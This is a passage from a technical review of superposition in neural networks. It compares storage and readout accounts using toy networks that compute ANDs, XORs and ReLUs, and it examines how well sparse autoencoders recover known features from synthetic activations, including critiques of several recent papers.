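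A 50-neuron layer must therefore approximate, but it may not have to approximate by much. If all inputs are equally common and all 55 targets count equally, the eigenvalues of the targets' covariance matrix give a lower limit on the total error of any linear readout:

| Neurons | Smallest possible share of variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 55 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.3% |
| 40 | 4.7% |
| 30 | 12.6% |
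| 20 | 20.5% |
| 10 | 28.4% |

With 50 neurons, there might be almost no difference between exact and approximate readout. Widths between 10 and 40 are more informative because they are more than enough for the ten features but clearly too small for the features and all their ANDs.

At 55 neurons, exact readout of these targets makes every other function of the input exactly readable too, since there are only 56 inputs and 56 independent functions, so comparing needed with unneeded functions is pointless. The comparison is sharpest at 30 neurons in the combined network, which is just enough for exact linear readout of the ten features and the 20 needed XORs. A layer that achieves this can't make any of the other 25 XORs exactly readable. (XOR is a + b − 2(a AND b), so counting XORs gives the same result as counting ANDs.) The output ReLUs turn negative readings into zero, so the network's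 own readings needn't be exact when the target is zero, but these neuron counts still apply to exact linear readouts of the hidden layer.

### Measuring overlap and recovery

With at most two features active, the hidden activations always have the form

$$h=h_0+\sum_i f_i\,w_i+\sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\,w_{ij}.$$

$h_0$ is the response when nothing is active, $w_i$ is the change when feature i alone turns on, and $w_{ij}$ is the additional change when i and j are on together. The experimenter can calculate all of these from the 56 responses. The $w_i$ give the Gram matrix for the original features, and a nonzero $w_{ij}$ means that the layer mixes i and j nonlinearly. The weights into the hidden layer need a separate measurement because they can overlap even when the $w_i$ don't.

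A Gram matrix can look tidy because the network has dropped some features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) therefore bases the storage prediction on the number of features the network actually represents, estimated from the lengths of their directions. Some directions have to overlap only when this number exceeds the width.

To measure recovery, the experimenter calculates R² for each feature under a linear decoder, a linear decoder followed by a ReLU, and a sparse decoder. Because there are only 56 inputs, the experimenter can also find the one whose response is closest to h, which shows whether the layer holds the information at all. Shi and colleagues suggest summarizing such results as a packing degree, the number of overlapping features that a given type of decoder recovers per neuron. A value above 1 means the layer holds more usable features than it has neurons.

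Fitted probes can understate what is linearly readable. Borobia and colleagues found that their fitting procedure sometimes chose a worse readout than the network's own, even though that was among the options. Least squares on all 56 inputs avoids this problem by giving the best linear readout exactly.

The experimenter also has to decide in advance which errors count. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, analysed a layer that stores d features along random directions, with k active at once, and reads the AND of every pair with a separate threshold unit. When k is very small compared with d, they found four different minimum widths for the same task:

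| Requirement | Threshold halfway between the cases | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong outputs per input approaches zero | 16 k ln d | 4 k ln d |
| Every output is right on nearly every input | 8 k ln d | 2 k ln d |

Measuring the average number of errors demands more width because the ANDs share features. One input can make a single feature hard to read and cause errors in many of the ANDs that use it. This raises the average a lot, even if the network gets every AND right on nearly all other inputs. Whether a network "computes all the ANDs" at some width can therefore depend on the standard used.

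### From decodable to used

A readable feature may still go unused. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, and the ten-feature networks give a test for each:

| Level | Claim | Test in the ten-feature networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess made without h | Any decoder beats a constant |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | A linear readout of XOR reaches, say, an R² of 0.95 |
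| 3. Identification | The feature's direction can be found from activations alone | A sparse autoencoder finds the known $w_i$ |
| 4. Functional substitution | Replacing h by its reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour | Outputs survive when the $w_{ij}$ terms are left out of h |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed route | Removing one $w_{ij}$ changes the XOR of i and j |
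| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of changes it wasn't fitted to | It predicts the outputs when three features are active |

Meeting one level doesn't imply meeting those below it. For instance, a decoder can recover a feature accurately even when nobody can identify its direction from samples, and a replacement that preserves the output may work differently inside. Finding a direction also doesn't establish that it has any effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) found autoencoder latents that matched a known direction almost perfectly but never became active when the feature was present.

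For the test at level 5, suppose features i and j are both on and the output for their XOR is correctly 0. In a network whose linear readings are exact, the contributions to this output are +1 from $w_i$, +1 from $w_j$ and −2 from $w_{ij}$. Removing $w_{ij}$ from h should therefore raise the XOR output to 2 and leave the outputs for i and j themselves at 1. In the storing network, the same removal should change little, even if a probe can read the XOR from its hidden layer. Removing a random vector of the same length instead shows how much of any effect comes from disturbing the layer in general.

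Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, offer another intervention for networks that spread each feature over a small group of neurons. They moved the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons belonging to another. If the choice of neurons identifies the feature, the strongest output should switch to the second feature, and it did for every pair they tried.

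### What each account predicts

| Measurement | Storage account | Readout account |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the ten feature directions once m reaches 10 | Vanishes | Can remain when the target requires XORs |
| Geometry when the target changes but the data doesn't | Stays the same | Changes according to which pairs the target needs |
| Linear readability of needed and unneeded XORs | About the same | Better for needed ones |

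These are the simplest versions of the two accounts. A network that outputs XORs accurately almost has to satisfy the last prediction of the readout account, so it matters more whether the overlap between the original features contributes to that accuracy. A defender of the storage account could also count the computed XORs as features. The combined network would then have to store 30 features instead of ten, so overlap should last until m reaches 30, and changing the target should change the geometry.

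That reply is reasonable, and a fourth network can test it. This network receives the 20 XORs as inputs, along with the ten features, and only has to reproduce all 30. Its outputs are the same as the combined network's, but its hidden layer doesn't have to compute the XORs. If the two networks arrange their feature directions in the same way at every width, storage is a sufficient explanation. If the arrangements differ, the cause is having to compute the XORs.

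If the geometry doesn't change with the target, a defender of the readout account could reply that the layer may be so wide that almost any nonlinear mixing makes the XORs readable. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test at smaller widths. If unneeded XORs are as readable as needed ones, the defender could say that the layer mixes everything in preparation for future tasks. That is much less plausible for a network trained on one fixed target than for the cortex, and the defender would have to give up the prediction that mixing depends on the task.

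It helps to write the predictions down before training, as Borobia and colleagues did for their widest networks. They predicted that the networks would handle 10.79 active features before a linear readout could fail, entered the number in the run's settings, and then measured 10.51.

### Controls

An untrained network with random weights and the same width, inputs and decoders shows how linearly readable the XORs are without training. A second baseline is a network in which no two XORs share a neuron. It computes as many XORs as it can with separate neurons and guesses the rest. A trained network's result can be credited to sharing only if it beats this baseline.

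The ample-width control repeats the test with at least 10 neurons for the storing network and at least 55 for the others. Any overlap that remains can't come from having too few neurons, but it could still be accidental. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights led one neuron to respond to several features, although each feature could have had its own neuron. Noise or a penalty favouring sparse activations could then preserve this overlap.

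Repeating the training from different random starting weights, called seeds, helps to show whether overlap is accidental. Accidental overlap should involve different pairs each time, whereas overlap that serves the XORs should involve the pairs whose XORs are needed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used ten seeds. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* used 1,000, because the networks were hard to train on sparse inputs, and kept only the best. The best run shows what the architecture can do but not how often training finds that solution, so an experimenter should report both the best result and how often training reaches it.

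If the features come from real data, the experimenter can test how much of the geometry is due to correlations between features by shuffling each feature's values across the inputs separately. This preserves how often each feature occurs but removes its correlations with the others. In the ten-feature case, it also removes the limit of two active features per input. About a quarter of the shuffled inputs would have three or more, so the count of 55 neurons would no longer apply.

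The loss function can change how a network distributes error across features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained the same small network to minimize either the squared error or its fourth power. With the squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest, but with the fourth power it spread the error almost evenly across all of them. An experimenter who changes the target should therefore keep the loss fixed and report the error for each feature as well as the average.

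Training also has to run long enough. Bal's audit reproduced the toy models of Elhage and colleagues with 20 features and 20 neurons, so every feature could have its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features still appeared to be in superposition when each was absent from 95% of inputs, and about 82% when each was absent from 99%. After 8,000 steps none did, and the reconstruction error was close to zero. The network learns rare features slowly because they appear in few training examples, so stopping early can leave features sharing dimensions that they would not share after full training.

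The measure itself may have contributed to this artefact. Bal's formula for feature dimensionality leaves out a factor of the feature vector's squared length, so a perpendicular feature can count as superposed because its vector is too long. When every feature is active on every input, the same formula gives each of 160 features its own dimension in a 20-neuron layer, which is impossible. Longer training removed the apparent superposition in the 20-feature case, whatever its source, but an experimenter should check the vectors' lengths and inner products directly before trusting a summary of them.

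## Testing storage: do sparse autoencoders recover known features?

If the storage account is right about a layer, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should be able to list the layer's features. The simplest test uses synthetic activations. Researchers choose the feature directions, generate activations as h = Wf, train an SAE on the activations alone, and compare its latents with the directions in W. The data fit the storage account by construction, so the test measures only whether the SAE can recover the features.

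### Scoring a match

The usual score for a feature is the cosine between its direction and that of the nearest latent:

$$\mathrm{recovery}(i)=\max_j\frac{w_i\cdot u_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|u_j\|}.$$

Researchers then choose a threshold and count a feature as recovered if its score is above it. The choice matters a lot, because in a large dictionary some latent will lie fairly close to any direction by luck. With 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions, the average score is already about 0.35, and the share of features that pass by chance is:

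| Threshold | Features "recovered" by a random dictionary |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% |
| 0.4 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% |

High thresholds make chance matches unlikely, but they give no credit for partial matches. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it counts as recovering both features at a threshold of 0.7 and neither at 0.8. One-to-one matching, which pairs each latent with at most one feature, prevents the double counting at 0.7.

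### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active per input. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. They tested four types of SAE. TopK keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does the same across a batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own.

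When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, close to the 65% minimum that Templeton and colleagues reported for their dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet. But these SAEs recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 had a match above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because TopK's hard limit on active latents reduces the number of alternative solutions that training can find, but they didn't test this.

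TopK's success is surprising because the layer is extremely crowded. The rough storage requirement from compressed sensing, k ln(d/k), is 101, almost exactly the layer's width. If every active feature has the value 1 and we read each feature along its own direction, interference has a standard deviation of about 0.45. On a typical input, about 13 of the 20 highest readings would then come from absent features. A simple encoder would therefore often choose the wrong latents even with a perfect dictionary, so finding the features' directions is a separate problem from reading their values on a given input.

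In a second version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in 100. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost exclusively the most common ones. The reconstruction objective provides little reward for recovering the rest, because at these frequencies the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%.

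### Dictionaries held close to random

On language models nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they restricted what training could change. One version fixed the latents' directions at random values, drawn to match the covariance of real activations. Another fixed the encoder's weights at random. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move, but only while its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. For BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with 160 latents active, the averages were:

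| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single latent at detecting a concept | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without changing the others. A language model wrote descriptions of the latents and used them to predict when each latent would be active. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

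Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the restricted versions "match" fully trained SAEs. No single version matched on every measure, and across the models and layers they tested, full training was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing. The results better support their milder conclusion that, if random components can score this well, a good score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's features.

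The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start. In 2,304 dimensions that is a very strong partial match, although it would fail a threshold of 0.8. Raising the required cosine with the start to 0.95 lowers the best reachable cosine with such a feature to about 0.31. Concept detection then fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681, so such partial matches probably don't explain most of the result.

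### Reconstruction error and feature error

An SAE can reconstruct h very well and still return the wrong feature values. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derived the gap between the two errors. Suppose the SAE has found every true direction, and let e be the list of errors in its feature values. The reconstruction error is then We, and

$$\|We\|^2-\|e\|^2=e^\top(W^\top W-I)\,e .$$

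An error e in the feature activations does not change the reconstruction if We = 0. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, such errors form a space of at least 3,100 dimensions.

In one example from Cui and colleagues, two features point in opposite directions and have values 1.0 and 0.8. The layer contains only their difference, so the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, but each value is wrong by 0.8. No decoder could do better, because the layer would be in the same state if the values really were 0.2 and 0. Cui and colleagues nevertheless treat the error as a limit of SAEs.

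They prove that an SAE with the true directions minimises the reconstruction error and returns every value correctly under three conditions:

- The SAE has at least as many latents as there are features.
- No two feature directions have a positive inner product.
- The features are so rare that almost no input has more than one active.

The second condition limits the guarantee to at most 2m features in m dimensions, because no larger set of nonzero vectors can avoid positive inner products. A layer of width 100 can therefore have at most 200 features. Cui and colleagues' experiment used 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40. Each latent responded to fewer features as the features became sparser, which is consistent with the direction of the theorem, although the theorem doesn't cover this case.

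They also claim that the solution is unique when the numbers of latents and features are equal. This seems to need a further condition, because their loss has no sparsity penalty. If four features point right, left, up and down in a plane, four latents rotated by 45 degrees also reconstruct every point exactly, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. An ordinary SAE penalty would be lower for the true directions, at 1 compared with 1.41 for the rotated ones when a single feature is active with value 1.

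### Correlated features and an encoder that overfits

Real features are rarely independent, and many are special cases of others, the way "golden retriever" is a special case of "dog". *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with both properties. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and on average about 34 are active per input. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of a parent can be active at a time. Random correlations also link the features.

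They gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents, because they expect any SAE for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. The main matching score is the average cosine (ignoring signs) between paired latents and features, using the one-to-one pairing that gives the highest total. Even a perfect score would leave three quarters of the features without a latent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also measured how well each latent detects its best-matching feature, using F1, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present). The best SAEs, of the Matryoshka type, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The two averages cover somewhat different sets of features, and the probes had thresholds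 tuned for F1, so these differences may explain part of the gap. Still, the probes show that a linear readout with a threshold could extract the information. Interference is also milder than in the 100-dimensional test, with a standard deviation of about 0.21 instead of 0.45 for features of value 1.

Allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision. Matryoshka SAEs had the best matching scores too, despite reconstructing poorly. The best reconstructions came from SAEs that use matching pursuit, which works as follows:

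1. Find the latent whose direction has the largest inner product with h.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution from h.
3. Repeat both steps on what remains, until k selections have been made.

Matching pursuit is a stronger encoder than the usual weighted sum and threshold, since each choice depends on the previous ones. But its latents matched the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the width from 1,536 to 256 dimensions, increasing the overlap between features, the other SAEs explained less of the variance. Matching-pursuit SAEs explained more, but their matching and F1 scores fell.

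Part of the reason may be that a given number of directions covers a lower-dimensional space more densely. Among 4,096 random directions, the best match for an arbitrary vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 in 768 dimensions and 0.22 in 256. Subtracting the vector's projection onto that direction removes about 2% of its squared length in 768 dimensions and 5% in 256. In a densely covered space, a method that repeatedly chooses the best direction for the remainder can therefore keep shrinking it, even with directions that correspond to no feature.

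Klindt and colleagues argue for more powerful encoders based on what an encoder could do with a suitable dictionary. Here, the encoder also affects which dictionary training finds. A stronger encoder can compensate for a wrong dictionary, which leaves less pressure to correct it.

### Known curves and surfaces

Some concepts may not have a single direction to recover. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, placed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. They summed points from a few shapes to make each activation, then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on these activations.

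Cosine matching fails on a circle because no one set of latents is the true one. Four latents pointing right, left, up and down in the circle's plane can reconstruct every point on it, but so can the same four after any rotation. An SAE could also use eight evenly spaced latents, one for each part of the circle. With only the best of the eight active at a time, it would still explain 95% of the variance.

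Bhalla and colleagues therefore scored groups of latents. An SAE "captures" a shape if a fixed group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the shape occupies, can reconstruct all of it. The SAEs captured shapes best with about four latents active per input. With fewer, they broke shapes into pieces handled by different latents, which the researchers call shattering, and with more, many redundant latents shared each shape, which they call dilution.

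The shapes could be recovered even outside the best range. Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to be active together or to exclude each other after accounting for the other latents. Latents that belonged to the same shape formed clear groups. On Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, SAEs spread shapes such as the sequence of years over many more latents than the shapes had dimensions. The same grouping method found temperature, colour and political bias, but Bhalla and colleagues call it a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the signal less clear.

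### What failure and success would mean

These failures are a reason to doubt that a sparse autoencoder's latents list the features in a trained model's layer, even when reconstruction is good and the latents are recognisable. They are not evidence against storage as an explanation of overlap, because the generators store the features by construction, and on SynthSAEBench the probes read them accurately.

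A perfect score wouldn't show what the overlap is for, because the generators have no next layer and no task. Even if the generator included a AND b as a feature and an SAE found it, we still wouldn't know whether any later computation depends on the AND. In terms of the six levels of claim, such a test can establish identification but not use.

Reconstruction can also be a poor guide to what a real model uses. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents in a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had two. Replacing the activity along that direction with activity from other inputs barely changed the model's output, at least after the first token.

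### Better training and more realistic data

Defenders of SAEs can point out that the right training sometimes works. The TopK result is the kind of toy-model evidence that Lewis Smith said he didn't know of. However, it holds only when the features are equally common and independent and the SAE starts with the right sizes. Korznikov and colleagues also present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

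They are more pessimistic about TopK on language models, where its restricted versions again scored nearly as well as the fully trained one. From this they suggest that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setup. That doesn't follow, because scores that don't distinguish a good dictionary from a partly random one can't show that TopK failed to find the features.

Their own results on SynthSAEBench suggest the opposite. TopK had an average best-match cosine of 0.644 with 20 latents active and 0.825 with 100, while the other three types stayed between 0.31 and 0.50. Matryoshka came last in these runs, although it had the best matching scores in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's runs, which didn't include TopK. The two papers used different training recipes and different scores, so the ranking of the methods isn't settled.

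Other changes to training may also help. Cui and colleagues gave less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix many features, which improved recovery of feature values on synthetic data when the features weren't very sparse. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, a similar weighting raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points. But partly random dictionaries also do well on interpretability scores, among other measures.

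The other defence is that the synthetic data are unfair. In the 100-dimensional test, a feature's largest overlap with any other feature averages about 0.36 in absolute value. On SynthSAEBench it is about 0.15, similar to what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. So the worst failures come from data that are probably more crowded than a language model's activations. Bhalla and colleagues add that an SAE may look unstable or uninterpretable because researchers inspect single latents when the model represents a curved shape. In their comparison, the latents differed considerably between SAEs, but the geometry of particular shapes was very similar.

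More realistic data can also make features harder to recover. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations between features would have this effect, and on SynthSAEBench stronger correlations generally lowered F1 slightly while improving reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs and their training are the bottleneck, since the synthetic data satisfy the assumption that features are directions. They consider the shortage of latents part of the problem to solve, because it makes an SAE more likely to blend correlated features into one latent.

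We can reasonably expect better SAEs, but anyone who claims that an SAE has listed a layer's features needs evidence that the same method recovers known features from comparable data. Nobody yet knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so it is hard to say which synthetic data are comparable.

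## Testing readout: small networks trained to compute known functions

Synthetic activations can show whether an autoencoder finds stored features, but no network computes anything from them. To test the readout account, researchers have trained small networks to output functions chosen in advance, such as absolute values, ReLUs and ANDs. In each case, neurons came to serve several features. The reason differed between networks, and in one the apparent benefit came from a flaw in the training labels.

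### One hundred absolute values from 40 neurons

Elhage and colleagues began with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons that only had to help reproduce the input. The hidden ReLUs were no use for this task, and training found ways around them. When the neurons had biases, for example, all the biases became positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. So Elhage and colleagues changed the target to the absolute value of each feature, which a network can build from two ReLU neurons:

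$$|f_i|=\mathrm{ReLU}(f_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-f_i).$$

The features were usually zero and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1. With three features and six neurons, the network learned this solution, with two neurons for each feature. The harder case had 100 features of decreasing importance and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features at two neurons each. When each feature was nonzero on at least 30% of inputs, every neuron still served a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly mixed, and at 0.1%, all of them were highly mixed.

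At intermediate sparsities, neurons for the most important features tended to stay pure, while several features shared each of the others. Many neurons had one large weight and several small ones, so their strongest activations came almost entirely from one feature. A researcher who looked only at those activations would think the neurons were pure. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had seen the same pattern in language models.

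They also traced how a lightly crowded network shares neurons. Suppose one neuron handles positive values of feature a and negative values of feature b. With input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1, each feature would wrongly add as much to the other's output as to its own. The trained network used unequal weights instead. With input weights of 2 and −½ and output weights of ½ and 2, the neuron gives:

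| Input | Neuron | Added to the output for a | Added to the output for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| a = 0, b = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

Feature a now interferes strongly with the output for b, while b barely affects the output for a. A second neuron fixes this by strongly inhibiting the output for b whenever a is positive. The total for b becomes negative, and the output ReLU sets it to zero. If both features are active, the inhibition can also suppress the correct answer for b, so the method depends on sparsity.

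The overlap in this network serves both purposes. The neurons are shared among computations, but the 100 outputs also pass through a 40-dimensional layer, which forces their directions to overlap whatever the outputs are. As its features became rarer, the earlier network, which only reproduced its input, shifted from pure to mixed neurons in much the same way. A layer with between 100 and 200 neurons would be more informative, because each output could have its own dimension but there wouldn't be two neurons for every feature. The experiment also lacks a control network that receives the absolute values as inputs and only has to reproduce them.

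### One hundred ReLUs from 50 neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, wanted a network on which to test a method for splitting trained weights into parts that each do one job. They trained 50 ReLU neurons on 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1. The target for each feature was

$$y_i=f_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(f_i).$$

The network first writes the features into a 1,000-dimensional vector along fixed random unit vectors. The neurons read from this vector and add their results to it. The network then reads the outputs along the same directions. The vector already contains $f_i$, so the neurons should only need to add $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_i)$.

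One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly, so a naive solution computes the outputs for 50 features and ignores the other 50. Each ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when active, so the average over all features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network's error was lower. Several neurons contributed to each output, and the splitting method found a separate component for each of the 100 functions.

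The network's solution looked like computation in superposition, but Braun and colleagues called it "compressed computation" because they suspected that it depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should. They couldn't determine whether it did.

### An accidental term in the target

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the random directions. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but their inner product typically has a size of about 0.03. If E is the matrix of these directions, reading the vector back gives $E^\top E f$ instead of f. To reach the target, the neurons have to make up the difference as well as compute the ReLUs:

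$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f)+Mf,\qquad M=I-E^\top E .$$

The target therefore contains a linear term that mixes every feature into the outputs for the others. To test whether this term mattered, Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network on the rewritten target, which let them choose M. The network no longer beat the naive loss with M = 0 and sparse inputs, but it did when M was a random matrix. The loss fell as the entries of M grew to about 0.03, then rose.

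Bhagat and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the mixing was only a training aid that led the network to a good solution it would otherwise miss. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without, its loss went straight back to the naive level.

When M = 0, sharing neurons can match the naive solution but can't beat it. Suppose only one feature is active at a time. When its value is 1, the correct list of 100 outputs is a column of the identity matrix, and the lists that the network produces for the 100 features form the columns of a matrix L. Every output is a weighted sum of the same 50 neurons, so L has rank at most 50, and its total squared error relative to the 100 × 100 identity is at least 50. The naive solution already achieves this minimum, with 50 columns exactly right and 50 columns of zeros. Responses to negative values can only add to the error.

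With the mixing term, the network has to approximate I + M instead of the identity. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches different directions. For the identity they are all 1, so it makes no difference which 50 directions the network covers. For I + M they range from about 0.3 to 1.5, so the error is smaller if the network covers the 50 directions with the largest singular values. The trained weights fit this explanation, since the neurons read and wrote mostly within the subspace of the top 50 singular vectors.

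The explanation is incomplete. Bhagat and colleagues constructed weights directly from M, and these weights beat the naive loss over a range of noise levels but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single runs, with no error bars. More runs would make the measurements more precise but would probably not change the main conclusion, because the rank argument holds for any random seed.

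So the neurons in the original network were shared among 100 outputs, but the sharing helped the network fit an accidental linear term, not compute ReLUs. A lack of space for the inputs didn't cause the sharing either, since the 100 features had 1,000 dimensions. The original experiment lacked a control in which the same task had exact labels. Without that control, the network looked like an example of computation in superposition because its weights were spread over all the features and it responded similarly to each one.

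### Why the exponent of the loss matters

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the path that had caused the mixing, so the target became exactly ReLU(f). Each feature was active with probability 0.02, so on average two were active at a time. The network handled only half the features when trained with squared error, but all of them when trained with the fourth power of the error. Heimersheim had also worked on both earlier papers.

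The rank argument can be extended to explain the change. Suppose that when one feature has the value 1, a network that shares neurons evenly gives s for that feature instead of 1. Because L has rank 50, the other 99 outputs can't all stay at zero. In the best even arrangement each of them is wrong by $s/\sqrt{99}$. The total errors are then

$$\text{squared: }(1-s)^2+s^2,\qquad \text{fourth power: }(1-s)^4+\frac{s^4}{99}.$$

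| Solution | Squared error per feature | Fourth-power error per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, 50 features exact and 50 ignored | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared, s = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| Shared, s = 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.0056 |

Under squared error, 99 small mistakes add up to as much as one large one. Under a fourth-power loss, the small mistakes add almost nothing, so spreading the error over many outputs lowers the loss. The same calculation favours sharing for every exponent above 2. This agrees with the experiments of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who found shared solutions at every exponent they tried (2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8).

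They measured how evenly the networks treated the features by dividing the standard deviation of the error across features by its mean. This ratio was 0.999 for squared error, as one would expect if half the features have no error and the rest have the same large one. For the higher exponents it was between 0.028 and 0.046, and it varied by at most 0.003 between random seeds. (The measurement covers each feature's own output when the feature is positive, so it leaves out the small errors in the other 99.)

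The calculation also predicts that the network will undershoot, outputting about 0.82 for an input of 1. The trained network's outputs had an average slope of 0.81. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim likewise explain the undershoot as a way to reduce leakage into the many inactive outputs.

This also explains an apparent conflict with the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, which share dimensions under ordinary squared error. Those models have a ReLU on the output that removes much of the interference. The compressed-computation network has a linear output, so every small error adds to the loss.

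### A code of five to seven neurons

Each feature in the fourth-power network has large positive weights, around 0.34, to between five and seven of the 50 neurons, and slightly negative weights to the rest. The neurons with large weights form the feature's codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, so the features are spread almost evenly across the neurons.

The trained output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the linear map that comes nearest to undoing them. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.996, and replacing the trained output weights with the pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15%. The transplant test by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, described earlier, showed that the choice of neurons identifies the feature and that the exact activation strengths matter much less.

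They then rebuilt the network from a very short description: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and one scale for the output. The losses, relative to the trained network, were:

| Network | Fourth-power loss |
|---|---|
| Trained | 1 |
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords, even load and small overlaps | 1.12 |
| Designed codewords, even load only | 1.67 |
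| Naive, with a constant guess for ignored features | 26 |
| Naive | 28 |
| Random | 56 |

A designed code works about as well as the trained one if its codewords overlap little. Which neurons each feature gets hardly matters, which makes sense because the task never combines two features. The remaining 12% or so comes from details of the weights that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim only partly understand. For instance, neurons in many codewords have smaller weights, but the weights also vary in designed codes where every neuron is in the same number of codewords.

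They also restored the random 1,000-dimensional embedding, but left out the path that had caused the mixing, and got the same solution. A network ten times larger, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, also spread its error evenly, but they didn't check whether it used the same code.

This is computation in superposition by the usual definition, because 50 neurons approximate 100 ReLUs, but it is much weaker evidence for the readout account. Each output depends on a single feature, so the network doesn't have to make any combination of features readable. The calculation above would be identical for a network that received the positive parts of the features as inputs and only had to reproduce them. The need to carry 100 results through 50 neurons can therefore largely explain the overlap, with the same neurons computing the ReLUs along the way.

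Computing does add one difficulty, because a feature with a negative value should have no effect but lowers the activity of any neuron it shares with another active feature. The missing control is a network that receives only the positive parts as inputs. It wouldn't have this problem, so comparing its code with the original network's would show how much the problem matters.

In Gibson's *Neural networks learn Bloom filters* (2026), a small ReLU network had to report which inputs were active, regardless of their size, which is close to pure storage. It also learned a binary code over its neurons, which suggests that the codes for storage and computation could be similar. (A Bloom filter compactly records which items are in a set by marking several shared positions for each item.) This paper, too, only partly explains the mechanism.

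### Every AND of 100 features

ANDs are a better test of readout because each output depends on two features. The universal-AND experiment in *Compressed Computation* used 100 binary features, with three active on each input, and typically 1,000 hidden neurons. A trained linear readout had to return the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of features. Most pairs have neither feature active, so the loss gave equal total weight to the cases with none, one or both active.

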